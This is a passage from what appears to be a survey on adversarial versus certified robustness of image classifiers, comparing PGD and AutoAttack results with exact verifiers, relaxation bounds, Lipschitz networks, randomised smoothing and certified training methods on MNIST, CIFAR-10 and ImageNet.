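On a small enough network, a complete verifier can settle every image, and the two parts of the gap can then be measured exactly. Tjeng and colleagues did this by translating the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, they add a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and require

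y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. A solver can therefore search over the on-off choices and solve the rest as a linear problem. If a is allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle from linear relaxation.

The following table gives their MNIST error rates as accuracies. The exact values lie between the accuracy after a PGD attack and the best certified accuracy from earlier work on the same networks. Each radius has its own network.

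| Network | ℓ∞ radius | After PGD | Exact | Earlier certificate | Missed by PGD | Lost to loose bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% | 9.76 | 13.51 |
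| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% | 0.71 | 5.67 |

Loose bounds account for most of each gap, but adversarial examples that PGD misses account for 16% of the gap at a radius of 0.1 and 42% at 0.4, where PGD overstates robust accuracy by almost ten points.

Tjeng and colleagues also examined which adversarial examples PGD misses. PGD nearly always succeeds if the closest adversarial example is much closer to the input than ε, but its success rate falls sharply as that distance approaches ε. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only from starting points that lead uphill to an adversarial example, and fewer starting points do so when the adversarial examples occupy only the edge of the ball. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have its adversarial examples just inside the radius, which would make it look robust under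 PGD.

Current tests probably miss fewer failures than this, because the analysis used a single random start per image. AutoAttack, a later test, missed failures on at most 0.64% of the images for another MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.3.

The adversarially trained network in the last row is the most similar to the PGD networks that MN-BaB failed to verify. Its accuracy under attack was close to its true robust accuracy, and most of the gap between the two numbers came from the verifier failing to prove robustness that was there. The same may be true of the larger networks, but a result from a 400-neuron MNIST network is weak evidence about CIFAR-10 networks with more than ten million parameters.

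### Time limits

One MNIST network shows all three causes. It has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, and its developers trained it using a semidefinite bound. At a radius of 0.1, PGD left 88.49% of the images correctly classified and the developers' verifier certified 65.23%, a gap of 23.26 points. Tjeng and colleagues gave their solver 1,200 seconds per image. The solver found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for 2.85% of the images, certified 69.19% and timed out on 16.45%.

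The older verifier had certified 372 of the 1,645 images on which the solver timed out. Together the two verifiers certify 72.91%. The original gap therefore consists of 2.85 points of missed adversarial examples, 7.68 points of robust images that the semidefinite bound was too loose to certify, and 12.73 points of images that neither verifier could settle.

A further experiment suggests that most of those last images were robust. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero, and scaled up the rest. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 95.82% to 95.78%, but timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23% and certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The share of images without a known adversarial example fell slightly, from 85.64% to 84.97%. Proofs about the modified network don't carry over to the original, but the two perform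 so similarly that the original's low certified accuracy was probably due mainly to the time limit.

Verification time again depended more on the number of unstable neurons than on network size. Two of the convolutional MNIST networks each had 4,804 ReLUs, but verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for the certifiably trained one and 136 seconds for the adversarially trained one. The first had about 121 neurons per image that the solver could not prove stable, compared with 546 for the second. The solver could also rule out more of the nine wrong classes in advance for the first network, about 6.6 compared with 3.1.

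### How far layer-by-layer bounds can go

Tighter relaxations can reduce the part of the gap caused by loose bounds, but a large family of methods has a common limit. In 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, showed that this limit applies to methods that relax each layer separately, as CROWN does. The tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU is the triangle, so none of these methods can do better than solving the problem exactly with a triangle for every unstable neuron. The paper also proved that the same limit applies to earlier methods that use the dual problem, which maximise a lower bound on the margin instead of minimising the margin directly.

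They then computed the limit to see how far the faster methods fell short of it. For every neuron, they solved one linear program for its lowest input and another for its highest, and then solved the final problem with the resulting triangles. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, again as accuracies. The exact verifier is the one by Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of one hour per image.

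| Share of test images | Ordinary training, radius 0.03 | Adversarial training, radius 0.1 | Certified training, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive PGD | 79.63% | 84.14% | 86.61% |
| No adversarial example found by the exact verifier | 79.57% | 83.75% | 85.55% |
| Certified by the exact verifier | 51.33% | 65.63% | 85.55% |
| Certified by the best layer-by-layer relaxation | 34.30% | 38.41% | 82.76% |
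| Certified by a fast relaxation | 24.15% | 28.66% | 81.68% |

For the adversarially trained network, PGD and the fast relaxation differ by 55.48 points. The tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation closes 9.75 of them. The exact verifier closes another 27.22 by proving images robust that no layer-by-layer relaxation can. Another 18.12 points are images still undecided after an hour each, and at least 0.39 are images with adversarial examples that PGD missed. On this network, the triangle relaxation accounts for more of the gap than the shortcuts used to speed it up.

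Salman and colleagues also found that, for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxations could certify. They used only ten images because each one required so much computation. Some of the difference may be due to PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

The limit does not apply to the semidefinite relaxation or to branch and bound. Salman and colleagues acknowledged that training can also get around the problem by producing networks on which even loose bounds are accurate. The certifiably trained network in the table is one example, and the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network is another. On the latter, even plain intervals give a certified accuracy within two points of the accuracy under attack.

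### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz certificate has no time limit to blame, so any gap must come from loose bounds or missed adversarial examples. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, tested such a network, BRONet, with AutoAttack. It computes its orthogonal matrices as

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which is orthogonal for any V with independent columns, so training can change V freely.

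The medium-sized version had a clean accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ2 radius | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 76.1% | 69.9% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 69.7% | 55.3% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 62.6% | 40.4% | 22.2 |

The gap grows with the radius, and on CIFAR-100 too it rises from 7.3 to 16.1 points. The CIFAR-10 figures roughly fit a simple model in which AutoAttack breaks each image at about twice its certified radius, so that certified accuracy at any radius equals accuracy under attack at double that radius. Certified accuracy is 69.9% at 36/255, and accuracy under attack is 69.7% at 72/255. Interpolating between the certified figures gives 62.6% at about 54/255, which matches accuracy under attack at 108/255. In this model, the gap at radius r is the accuracy that the network loses under attack between r and 2r, an interval that gets longer as r grows.

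One reason for the twofold gap is that the certificate assumes the scores change as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows, in the worst possible direction, all the way to the boundary. This rarely happens in a real network. In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, multiplying the layer norms also gave half the true distance. But AutoAttack may have missed closer adversarial examples, and no exact verifier is available to rule this out. BRONet's medium version has 37 million parameters, while a study of ℓ2 verification cited by Mao and colleagues used networks with 192 hidden neurons.

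Measuring the two figures in different norms widens the gap further. Lai and colleagues ran an ℓ∞ AutoAttack on the larger version of BRONet and found an accuracy of 68.8% at 2/255, slightly above the MTL-IBP network's 67.69%. To cover that ℓ∞ ball, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of √3,072 × 2/255, or about 111/255. The larger version's certified accuracy was only 42.5% at the smaller radius of 108/255, so its ℓ∞ gap at 2/255 is at least 26 points, compared with 3.28 for MTL-IBP. The gap is larger partly because the ℓ2 certificate must also cover many changes that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot make.

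### Smoothed classifiers

The largest reported differences are for randomised smoothing. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers on 200 images. The classifiers were an ordinary ResNet-50 with noise levels of 0.05 and 0.15, and a version trained on noisy images with a noise level of 0.25. The changes needed to fool them were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii.

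Part of the difference arises because the certificate must hold for the worst base classifier consistent with the votes. At σ = 0.05, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.19.

But the ratio depends equally on the attacks, which were weak. All three used only the predicted label and made at most 2,000 queries, while an ImageNet image has 150,528 values to change. An attacker with access to the network could instead use averaged gradients, as Croce and Hein did to lower the accuracy of nine other randomised models.

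The voting also interfered with the attacks. Each attack uses a binary search to find the boundary between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. Near the boundary, two votes on the same image can give different answers, so the search may stop in the wrong place. One attack, HSJA, estimates the direction of the boundary from that point, and it sometimes crashed because all its test points received the same label. Maho and colleagues found that the attacks needed larger changes to the image when the classifier used fewer votes. The certificate describes the ideal smoothed classifier, which does not depend on the number of votes. Its nearest adversarial example therefore does not move, so the extra distance must come from the randomness of the vote.

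They considered this randomness a useful practical defence, and it may well be one against attackers who see only labels. But the factor of 30 is an unreliable measure of how conservative the certificates are, because the nearest adversarial example could lie anywhere between the certified radius and the distance at which the attacks succeeded.

The certified radius and the distance under attack also responded differently to noise. The network trained on noisy images had larger certified radii at σ = 0.25 than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15, but the attacks needed changes of about the same size to fool either network. Against one attack, RayS, the noise-trained network was less robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 without smoothing. Choosing the noise level by certified radius would therefore lead to more noise than choosing it by these attacks.

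## Training against attacks and training for certificates

How easily a verifier can prove a network's robustness depends largely on the loss that the network learned to minimise. An ordinary network learns by adjusting its weights to lower its loss on the training images. A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the perturbation set, so the quantity to minimise is the worst-case loss,

L\*(x) = max loss(x′), taken over all x′ in P(x),

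averaged over the training images. Computing it exactly for every image at every step would take far too long, so training uses a bound instead. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD and uses the loss at the point it finds, L_adv. Classical certified training computes lower bounds on the margins, usually with IBP, and uses the loss the network would have if all those margins occurred together, L_IBP. For every image,

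L_adv ≤ L\* ≤ L_IBP.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin. The losses below are for the two-neuron network from earlier sections, with c = 1.5 and a radius of 1.

| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| IBP bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.47, which an attack finds if it reaches x = 1 or x = −1. If the attack gets stuck at x = 0, it finds a loss of only 0.20, and the network then trains as it would without an attack.

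### What each objective neglects

Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points the attack finds. L_adv does not reward narrow intervals or stable neurons, so the network can fit the training data with many large weights whose effects cancel. A verifier then has to account for these cancellations. Stronger attacks help a little. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that networks trained with ten PGD steps had a lower IBP loss than those trained with five, but IBP could not certify any images for either group.

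L_IBP has the opposite fault of penalising failures that cannot happen. Suppose both neurons of the example network respond with strength a, so that the margin is c − a|x|. At a radius of 1, the network is robust if c is greater than a, but IBP certifies it only if c is greater than 2a. A network trained on the IBP loss therefore learns to respond to its input only half as strongly as robustness allows. In a deep network, IBP's overestimate grows from layer to layer, and the weak responses make it harder to tell the classes apart. IBP training at a radius of 2/255 gave the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in the previous section a clean accuracy 21 points lower than adversarial training did.

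IBP training is also hard to get right, because the intervals of a newly initialised deep network can be enormous. Developers therefore use shallow networks and special initial weights, and raise the radius gradually from zero over many passes through the data.

### Certified training under attack

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) tested whether certified training, which guards against every attack at once, also produces higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training. They ran AutoAttack on networks trained adversarially and on networks trained with four certified methods. COAP uses a linear relaxation, the tightest of the four. CROWN-IBP combines linear bounds with intervals, and IBP and Fast-IBP use intervals alone. The table gives the accuracies under attack.

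| Training | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.4 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 67.9% | 62.2% | 30.2% | 70.2% |
| COAP | 19.4% | 57.3% | 22.5% | 55.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.0% | 50.2% | 32.7% | 22.0% |
| IBP | 85.3% | 47.4% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Fast-IBP | 89.6% | 52.4% | 32.5% | 15.1% |

Adversarial training had clearly higher accuracy under attack than certified training at the small ℓ∞ radius and in ℓ2, and higher clean accuracy throughout. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, certified training trailed by up to 35 points in clean accuracy and up to 20 points under attack. At large ℓ∞ radii, certified training can be more accurate under attack. On MNIST at radius 0.4, the certified training method Fast-IBP led by more than 20 points.

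De Bartolomeis and colleagues then studied what widens the difference between adversarial training and COAP, partly on artificial data in which the two classes lie on two spheres, one inside the other. The difference grew with a larger perturbation radius, a smaller distance between the classes, and perturbations that point more directly at the boundary between them. To test the last factor, they limited the attacker to a few random directions, then added more while keeping the radius fixed. The difference on the spheres grew to 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 points in accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, it grew to 15 and 5 points, respectively.

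All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons during training, and unstable neurons loosen the relaxation. De Bartolomeis and colleagues therefore suggest that these neurons cause the loss of accuracy. Their evidence for this is a correlation, and they acknowledge that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed.

The four certified methods date from 2018 to 2021, and later methods trail adversarial training by less. In the CTBENCH comparison in the previous section, MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack was about five points below that of adversarial training at 2/255 and level with it at 8/255.

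### Why looser bounds can train better

At the larger ℓ∞ radii, training with a tighter upper bound usually doesn't produce better networks, even though the bound is closer to the loss that training is supposed to minimise. Networks trained with plain intervals often end up with higher certified accuracy than networks trained with linear relaxations, a result known as the paradox of certified training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) summarise two explanations in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

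Jovanović and colleagues' explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. For example, CROWN uses a line as the lower bound for each unstable ReLU. A common rule is to use y = z if the range of the neuron's input z reaches further above zero than below it, and y = 0 otherwise. If the range is [−1, 0.99], the line is y = 0 and its lowest value is 0. If a tiny change in one weight makes the range [−1, 1.01], the line becomes y = z and its lowest value drops to −1. The loss jumps, and the gradient before the change does not reflect the jump. Interval bounds change smoothly enough to avoid such jumps. De Bartolomeis and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lee and colleagues that the choice of relaxation affects how smooth the loss is.

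The other explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that IBP training produces networks on which interval bounds lose little precision. Suppose one neuron computes x, another computes −x, and the next layer adds them. The sum is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1] the interval bound is [−2, 2]. If both neurons compute x, the sum is 2x, and the bound [−2, 2] is exact. The IBP loss therefore pushes the network towards paths that agree in sign. According to them, training with tighter relaxations does not have this effect. The two explanations are compatible, and the second also helps explain why clean accuracy falls, since a network that avoids cancellation can represent fewer functions.

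De Bartolomeis and colleagues report that the paradox disappears in ℓ2 and at small ℓ∞ radii, where COAP was the best certified method on CIFAR-10. Their results only partly support this, because they measured accuracy under attack, but the paradox is about certified accuracy. Tighter bounds also did not consistently give better results. In ℓ2 at radius 36/255, plain IBP beat the tighter CROWN-IBP by ten points. COAP's success in ℓ2 is still plausible, because intervals approximate a round ball poorly and may lose more precision there than their smoother loss makes up for.

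### Losses between the two bounds

Newer methods combine attacks with interval bounds. SABR first attacks the image, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point it found, rather than over the whole perturbation set. The box has radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and SABR moves its centre if necessary to keep the box inside the perturbation set.

On the example network with ε = 1 and τ = 0.2, suppose the attack finds x = 1. SABR moves the centre to 0.8, so the box is [0.6, 1]. The second neuron is off throughout this box, and IBP gives a lowest margin of 0.5, which is the true worst-case margin. But if the attack gets stuck at 0, the box is [−0.2, 0.2] and the lowest margin is 1.1, which gives a loss of 0.29, well below the true worst-case loss of 0.47.

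The SABR loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because SABR's box leaves out most of the perturbation set and the worst point may lie outside the box.

MTL-IBP uses the whole perturbation set but averages the two losses:

L = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adv.

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. With α = 0.1 and a successful attack, the example network has a loss of 0.52, slightly above the true worst case. With the stuck attack, the loss is 0.28, which is again too low. The loss can fall on either side of the true value because it averages a lower and an upper bound.

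The training loss doesn't affect whether the final certificates are valid. It only determines the network's weights, and a sound verifier's proofs about the finished network hold however those weights were chosen. At worst, a bad loss produces a network with few certified images.

The combined methods work because they can rely on a strong verifier afterwards. A network trained on the full IBP loss has to be simple enough for IBP to certify, while a network trained with SABR or MTL-IBP can leave some of the work to branch and bound, as the MTL-IBP network in the previous section did. (A related method, TAPS, trains the first part of the network with IBP and the second with an attack, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the intervals' overestimate.)

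A variant called Exp-IBP multiplies the losses instead of adding them:

L = L_IBP^α × L_adv^(1−α).

The difference is small when both losses are moderate, but it matters in deep networks, where the IBP loss can be huge. If L_adv = 1, L_IBP = 1,000,000 and α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a loss of about 100,000, nearly all of it from the IBP term, while Exp-IBP gives about 4. Reducing α enough to keep the sum small makes the IBP term too weak once the IBP loss has come down. De Palma and colleagues saw both problems when they trained an 18-layer network for IBP-certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Exp-IBP reached almost 20%, while MTL-IBP stayed near zero.

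### Preventing a failure of cheap adversarial training

The same combination can serve adversarial training. PGD with ten steps needs ten gradient computations per batch before each weight update, so researchers have tried to use a single step. The simplest version, FGSM, moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Training with it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the single-step attack but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. Adding random noise before the step helps, but the best-known version, N-FGSM, still fails at large radii.

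De Palma and colleagues combined certified training with such single-step attacks, tuning it for accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy. With FGSM alone on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD collapsed about halfway through training at 8/255, and by the third pass through the data at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii. ForwAbs, a penalty they designed that needs less computation, also prevented the collapse. It passes the input widths through the network once, using the absolute values of the weights and ignoring the ReLUs, and adds the resulting output width to the loss.

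The interval term probably works by keeping the network close to linear within the perturbation set. Single-step attacks fail when the network bends so sharply that the gradient at the start of the step poorly predicts the loss at the end, and narrow intervals limit how much the network can bend.

The following table gives accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer network trained on a long schedule. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM as their attack.

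| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |
| IBP, no attack | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% |

At 24/255, pure IBP training did better than ten-step PGD, although it used no adversarial examples. IBP also certified 16.56% of the images, so almost all of the images the network classified correctly under attack were proven robust. At 16/255, IBP's lead over ten-step PGD is within the reported variation.

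These accuracies are low, however. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust at any radius and gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right. The IBP network beats it by less than seven points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, every certified method did worse than five-step PGD at 24/255. MTL-IBP even made collapse more likely in one setting with photographs of house numbers. De Palma and colleagues describe the limitations on harder datasets as severe.

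Their results agree with those of De Bartolomeis and colleagues more than the two papers' titles suggest. In both, interval training does well under attack at large ℓ∞ radii and on easy data, and adversarial training does better elsewhere. The results differ on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Fast-IBP was about two points ahead in one study and IBP was about eleven points behind ten-step PGD in the other. Much of this difference comes from the adversarially trained baselines, which reached 30.2% and 40.14% respectively. A claim that certified training matches adversarial training at this radius therefore depends heavily on how strong the baseline is.

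### Learning from a robust teacher

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues proposed in June 2026, keeps the structure of MTL-IBP but changes the adversarial part. They first train a network adversarially. This teacher classifies the unchanged image, and a second network, the student, has to give the same class probabilities on an attacked version of the image:

L = α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x′).

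KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The attack targets the student, and both networks have the same seven-layer architecture. The intervals apply only to the student, so the teacher doesn't have to be certifiable.

Melis and colleagues prove that the KL term gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. These probabilities set a finite target for the margins. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best margin between them is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the margin. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, though they do not test this explanation separately.

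Matching the teacher on attacked images is essential. At 8/255, a student trained without the interval term to match its teacher only on unchanged images had a clean accuracy of 81.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.52%, compared with 42.48% for its teacher.

Because the two networks share an architecture, comparing them shows what it costs to make a network certifiable.

| CIFAR-10 radius | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
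|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers' zeros were measured on only the first ten test images. At 2/255, the student loses 9 points of clean accuracy and 4 points of accuracy under attack. At 8/255, it loses 20 and 5 points, respectively.

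AD-CERT's lead over earlier certified methods is small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 65.08%, compared with 64.60% for CC-DIST, which trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. At 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.84% and CC-DIST 35.52%, but another AD-CERT run in the same paper certified 35.60%, a lead of only 0.08 points. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, AD-CERT certified 28.19% with a tuned setting and 27.68% without, compared with CC-DIST's published 27.88%.

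Melis and colleagues also ran both methods with the same teacher, settings and verifier, and AD-CERT scored 5.40 points higher at 2/255. But CC-DIST certified only 59.80% in that comparison, almost five points below its published result. The researchers acknowledge that more tuning could reduce the difference.

### The leading results

The leading models for accuracy under attack and for certified accuracy come from different lines of research and are often evaluated at different radii or in different norms. The accuracies under attack below are the top RobustBench entries that Bunzel lists in July 2026. All three use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a robust network after training. The certified ℓ∞ results come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, and the certified ℓ2 results come from LipNeXt, the Lipschitz architecture of Hu and colleagues.

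| Data | Norm and radius | Model | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |
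| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

Only the first two rows share a dataset, norm and radius. SortNet, a specialised 1-Lipschitz architecture, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, about 35 points below the leading model's accuracy under attack. At 2/255 it reaches 56.94%, a weaker result for that radius.

That 35-point difference is between two different networks, so it is not a gap in the sense used so far. Most of it probably comes from differences in network size and training data. AD-CERT's seven-layer student certifies 35.84% at 8/255, and its adversarially trained teacher reaches 41.99% under AutoAttack, only six points higher. The teacher, also a small network, scores 33 points below the leaderboard's much larger one. Adversarial training has benefited from larger networks far more than IBP-based training has, because intervals widen with every layer.

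The largest ℓ2 radius reported for LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 is 108/255, or about 0.42, while RobustBench uses 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8% at 0.5, at least 31 points below the 87.28% that the leading RobustBench model achieves under attack. Using randomised smoothing, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% of CIFAR-10 images at exactly 0.5, though only with a probabilistic guarantee.

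The two ImageNet rows cannot be compared. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image, but LipNeXt's largest radius is 1.

### Scaling certified networks in ℓ2

LipNeXt shows that certified networks can benefit from size too, provided the guarantee does not loosen as they grow. Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer networks of different widths on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and using 128 layers did not raise it further.

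On all 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.1% to 22.4%. An earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters had reached 14.2%. At the smaller radius of 36/255, a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 41.2%, only half a point more than BRONet, which has 86 million parameters but was trained with additional generated images. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, so no single network achieved both results.

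Extra data matters at least as much on CIFAR-10. Without it, increasing LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The larger network had overfitted the 50,000 training images. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raised its certified accuracy to 54.9%.

Randomised smoothing still certifies a much larger share of images on ImageNet, though it needs far more computation per image. At the same ℓ2 radius of 1, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of their test images, more than twice the share certified for LipNeXt.

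### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a new model with earlier robust models, which hides how much accuracy all of them have lost. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| RobustBench track | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with a similar architecture | Same architecture only |
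|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The first column combines the accuracy lost to robustness with the accuracy gained from better architectures, so the last column is the better measure. It covers only 90 of the 186 models, because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for many of the robust networks' architectures.

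Matching the architecture doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, contrary to Bunzel's claim. The accuracies for ordinary models come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ used additional data. These differences can make it look as if robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. For example, the leading ℓ2 model has a clean accuracy of 95.51%, slightly above the 95.34% of its ordinary counterpart, but that counterpart is a smaller network from 2016.

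The averages also include old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points, about half the average gap for the whole track. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models still trail by 21.21 points.

Certified training reduces accuracy more than adversarial training does, and Bunzel's figures do not include certified training. AD-CERT's losses of 9 and 20 points are relative to a teacher that had already lost accuracy through adversarial training.

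### A ceiling set by the data

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, however good the training. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes when the same input can belong to more than one class, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. A proposed upper limit on certified accuracy applies the same reasoning to perturbation sets. If the perturbation sets of two inputs from different classes overlap, a classifier cannot be both correct and robust on both inputs, because it can give only one answer at a shared point.

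Suppose that inputs of class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, inputs of class B are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and both classes are equally common. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1 makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs. With a perturbation radius of 0.1, it is not robust for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, which are 10% of the total. Moving the switch point to 1.1 makes every A input robust but doubles the number of B inputs that are not. No classifier can exceed 90% robust accuracy on this problem, so no verifier can certify more than that.

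The argument is sound, but estimating the ceiling for real images requires knowing how the classes are distributed near their boundary, which a test set alone can't show. If every two test images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, some function is robust and correct on all of them, such as one that labels each input by its nearest test image. In that case, a ceiling below 100% has to come from a model of the images outside the test set, and it is only as reliable as that model. It also depends on the assumptions that the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set and that the classifier must always answer.

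The ceiling limits the robust accuracy of every classifier, certified or not. An estimate of the ceiling well below 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would mean that either the estimate is wrong or AutoAttack has missed many failures in the leading model. The ceiling could explain why certified accuracy stays below 100%, but not why certified training does worse than adversarial training on the same data.

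The experiment with two spheres shows that certified training can fall short even when the data don't limit robustness. The spheres were 20 apart and the perturbation radius was 5, so a classifier with its boundary halfway between them would have been perfectly accurate and robust. Yet COAP's accuracy under attack was up to 45 points lower than that of adversarial training.

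## How papers report the two figures and how to compare them

Of the seven leading results in the previous section, only AD-CERT's includes both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for the same network. Researchers usually publish the figure they compete on within their own line of work, at the radii that earlier papers in that line used. Comparing two methods therefore often requires converting published numbers first, and some comparisons are impossible.

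### What each line of research reports

| Line of research | Usual figures | Usual radii on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack | ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ certified training | Clean accuracy, certified accuracy, sometimes accuracy under attack | ℓ∞ 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Lipschitz networks | Clean accuracy, certified accuracy | ℓ2 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 |
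| Randomised smoothing | Certified accuracy at a series of radii, average certified radius | ℓ2 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and so on |

The radii for Lipschitz networks, 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, are ℓ2 lengths of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. They are easy to mistake for ℓ∞ radii, which are also often written as fractions of 255.

Smoothing papers can report a curve, because each input gets its own certified radius. The height of the curve at radius r is the share of inputs that the classifier classifies correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. A paper can pick the best noise level at each radius, and it can also change the classifier itself. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines several networks and uses one voting rule for small radii and another for large ones, but anyone deploying the classifier has to choose one rule before it is attacked.

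### The average certified radius

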